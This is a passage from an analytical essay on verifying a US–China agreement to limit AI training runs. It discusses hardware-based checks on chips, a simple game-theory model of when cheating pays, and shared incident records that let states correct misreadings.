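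Military data centers are the hardest case. Leaving them out of an agreement gives both sides an obvious place to hide a forbidden run, but including them means that two rival militaries would have to open some of their most secret buildings to each other's checks. Aarne and Petrie hope that hardware could verify some facts about sensitive systems without exposing the rest, though they describe some of their own military ideas as highly speculative.

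### Limiting the gain from cheating first

Even imperfect verification can be enough if it catches cheaters before they gain much. Aarne and Petrie show this with a simple model of two rival powers. Continued agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth *U*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. An open race ends in catastrophe with probability *P*. If it doesn't, the side that cheated first wins with probability *w*. Cheating first is therefore worth *U* × (1 − *P*) × *w*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

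If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, neither side will cheat unless doing so gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Cheating never pays if *P* is above 1 − 1/*U*, because even certain victory wouldn't be worth the risk. (Aarne and Petrie print this condition as *P* above 1/*U*, which gives the same answer only when *U* is 2.)

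The speed of detection can change which game the two states are playing. Suppose winning is worth 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. An open race with even odds is worth 0.90 to each side, so both prefer the agreement. If slow detection gives the first cheater a 60 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.08, which is more than keeping the agreement, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If faster detection cuts that chance to 52 percent, cheating is worth 0.94, which is less than keeping the agreement, and the game becomes an assurance game.

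The result depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. A government might reasonably prefer living under a rival's dominance to nuclear war or loss of control over AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, and winning is again worth 1.5, the limit falls from 74 to 68 percent. Cheating becomes more tempting because the cheater has less to fear from losing the race it starts.

A state that is already far ahead may not want to sign. With an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, the leader would get a payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement, so it would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent or if the follower offered better terms. This is the reverse of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, in which the leader makes the sacrifice.

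Whether chips only report violations or also block them affects how much a cheater can gain, too. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they do but don't stop anyone from breaking the limit. If the United States cheats, China finds out and can start its own training run the same day. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and neither government can change the rules without the other's signature. But a government that secretly found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked, and then refuse to sign the update that would unlock them.

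For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based kind would probably be more stable. Its weakness is that both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse would lead straight into a very fast race. It also fails if a short burst of cheating could win a decisive advantage. They consider this implausible if checks are nearly immediate, because the cheater would have to finish within hours. Verification would be much less reassuring if it took months to detect a secret run.

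Verification can also help after a breach. A state that has cheated could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. Accepting would be evidence of good faith, because a government with other secret sites would risk exposing them. But after discovering one secret data center, the other side would wonder how many others it had missed, and inspecting known sites can't answer that.

### Turning a private misreading into a public one

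Shared evidence can also protect states that haven't cheated, because it can make a private misperception public, and two normal states can recover from a public one. Suppose the chips at an American data center sent the same record to Washington and Beijing at the same time. If the record contained a false alarm, American officials would know why China was about to suspend the training limit. They could explain the alarm and wouldn't mistake the suspension for an unprovoked breach of the agreement.

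An incident channel could serve the same purpose if each government used it to report its suspicions before retaliating. The governments would need an agreed list of reportable events and a deadline for each report. Washington and Beijing have published neither for the channel they agreed to in September 2026.

Reports should be signed and timestamped so that neither government can revise its story later. If the shared record showed that a state had read its rival correctly, that state would also struggle to excuse a deliberate defection as a misreading. The suspected side would then need a fixed period, perhaps a few days, to answer before the other suspended anything. The exception would be a breach so dangerous that even a short delay could do lasting harm, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on what qualifies.

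An incomplete shared record clears most innocent states, but it makes the rest look guiltier than they would without it. In the earlier example of a private misperception, 7.8 of the 27.8 apparent defectors were innocent, so American mistrust rose to 0.72. Suppose a shared record reveals four out of every five misreadings. If China appears to defect and the record shows no error, only about 1.6 innocent cases remain beside the 20 hostile ones, and mistrust should rise to 0.93.

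Each side most fears a secret training run at an unregistered site, which is also the breach a shared record is least likely to cover. Evidence of it would come from spies and satellites, so both governments would be back in the case where evidence is private. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to pass such suspicions to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons. A government could then name a building and ask for an inspection without saying how it had learned about the site, though a long series of requests might reveal its methods anyway. A refusal would count against the other side, but less so if the building belonged to its military, since an innocent government might also refuse.
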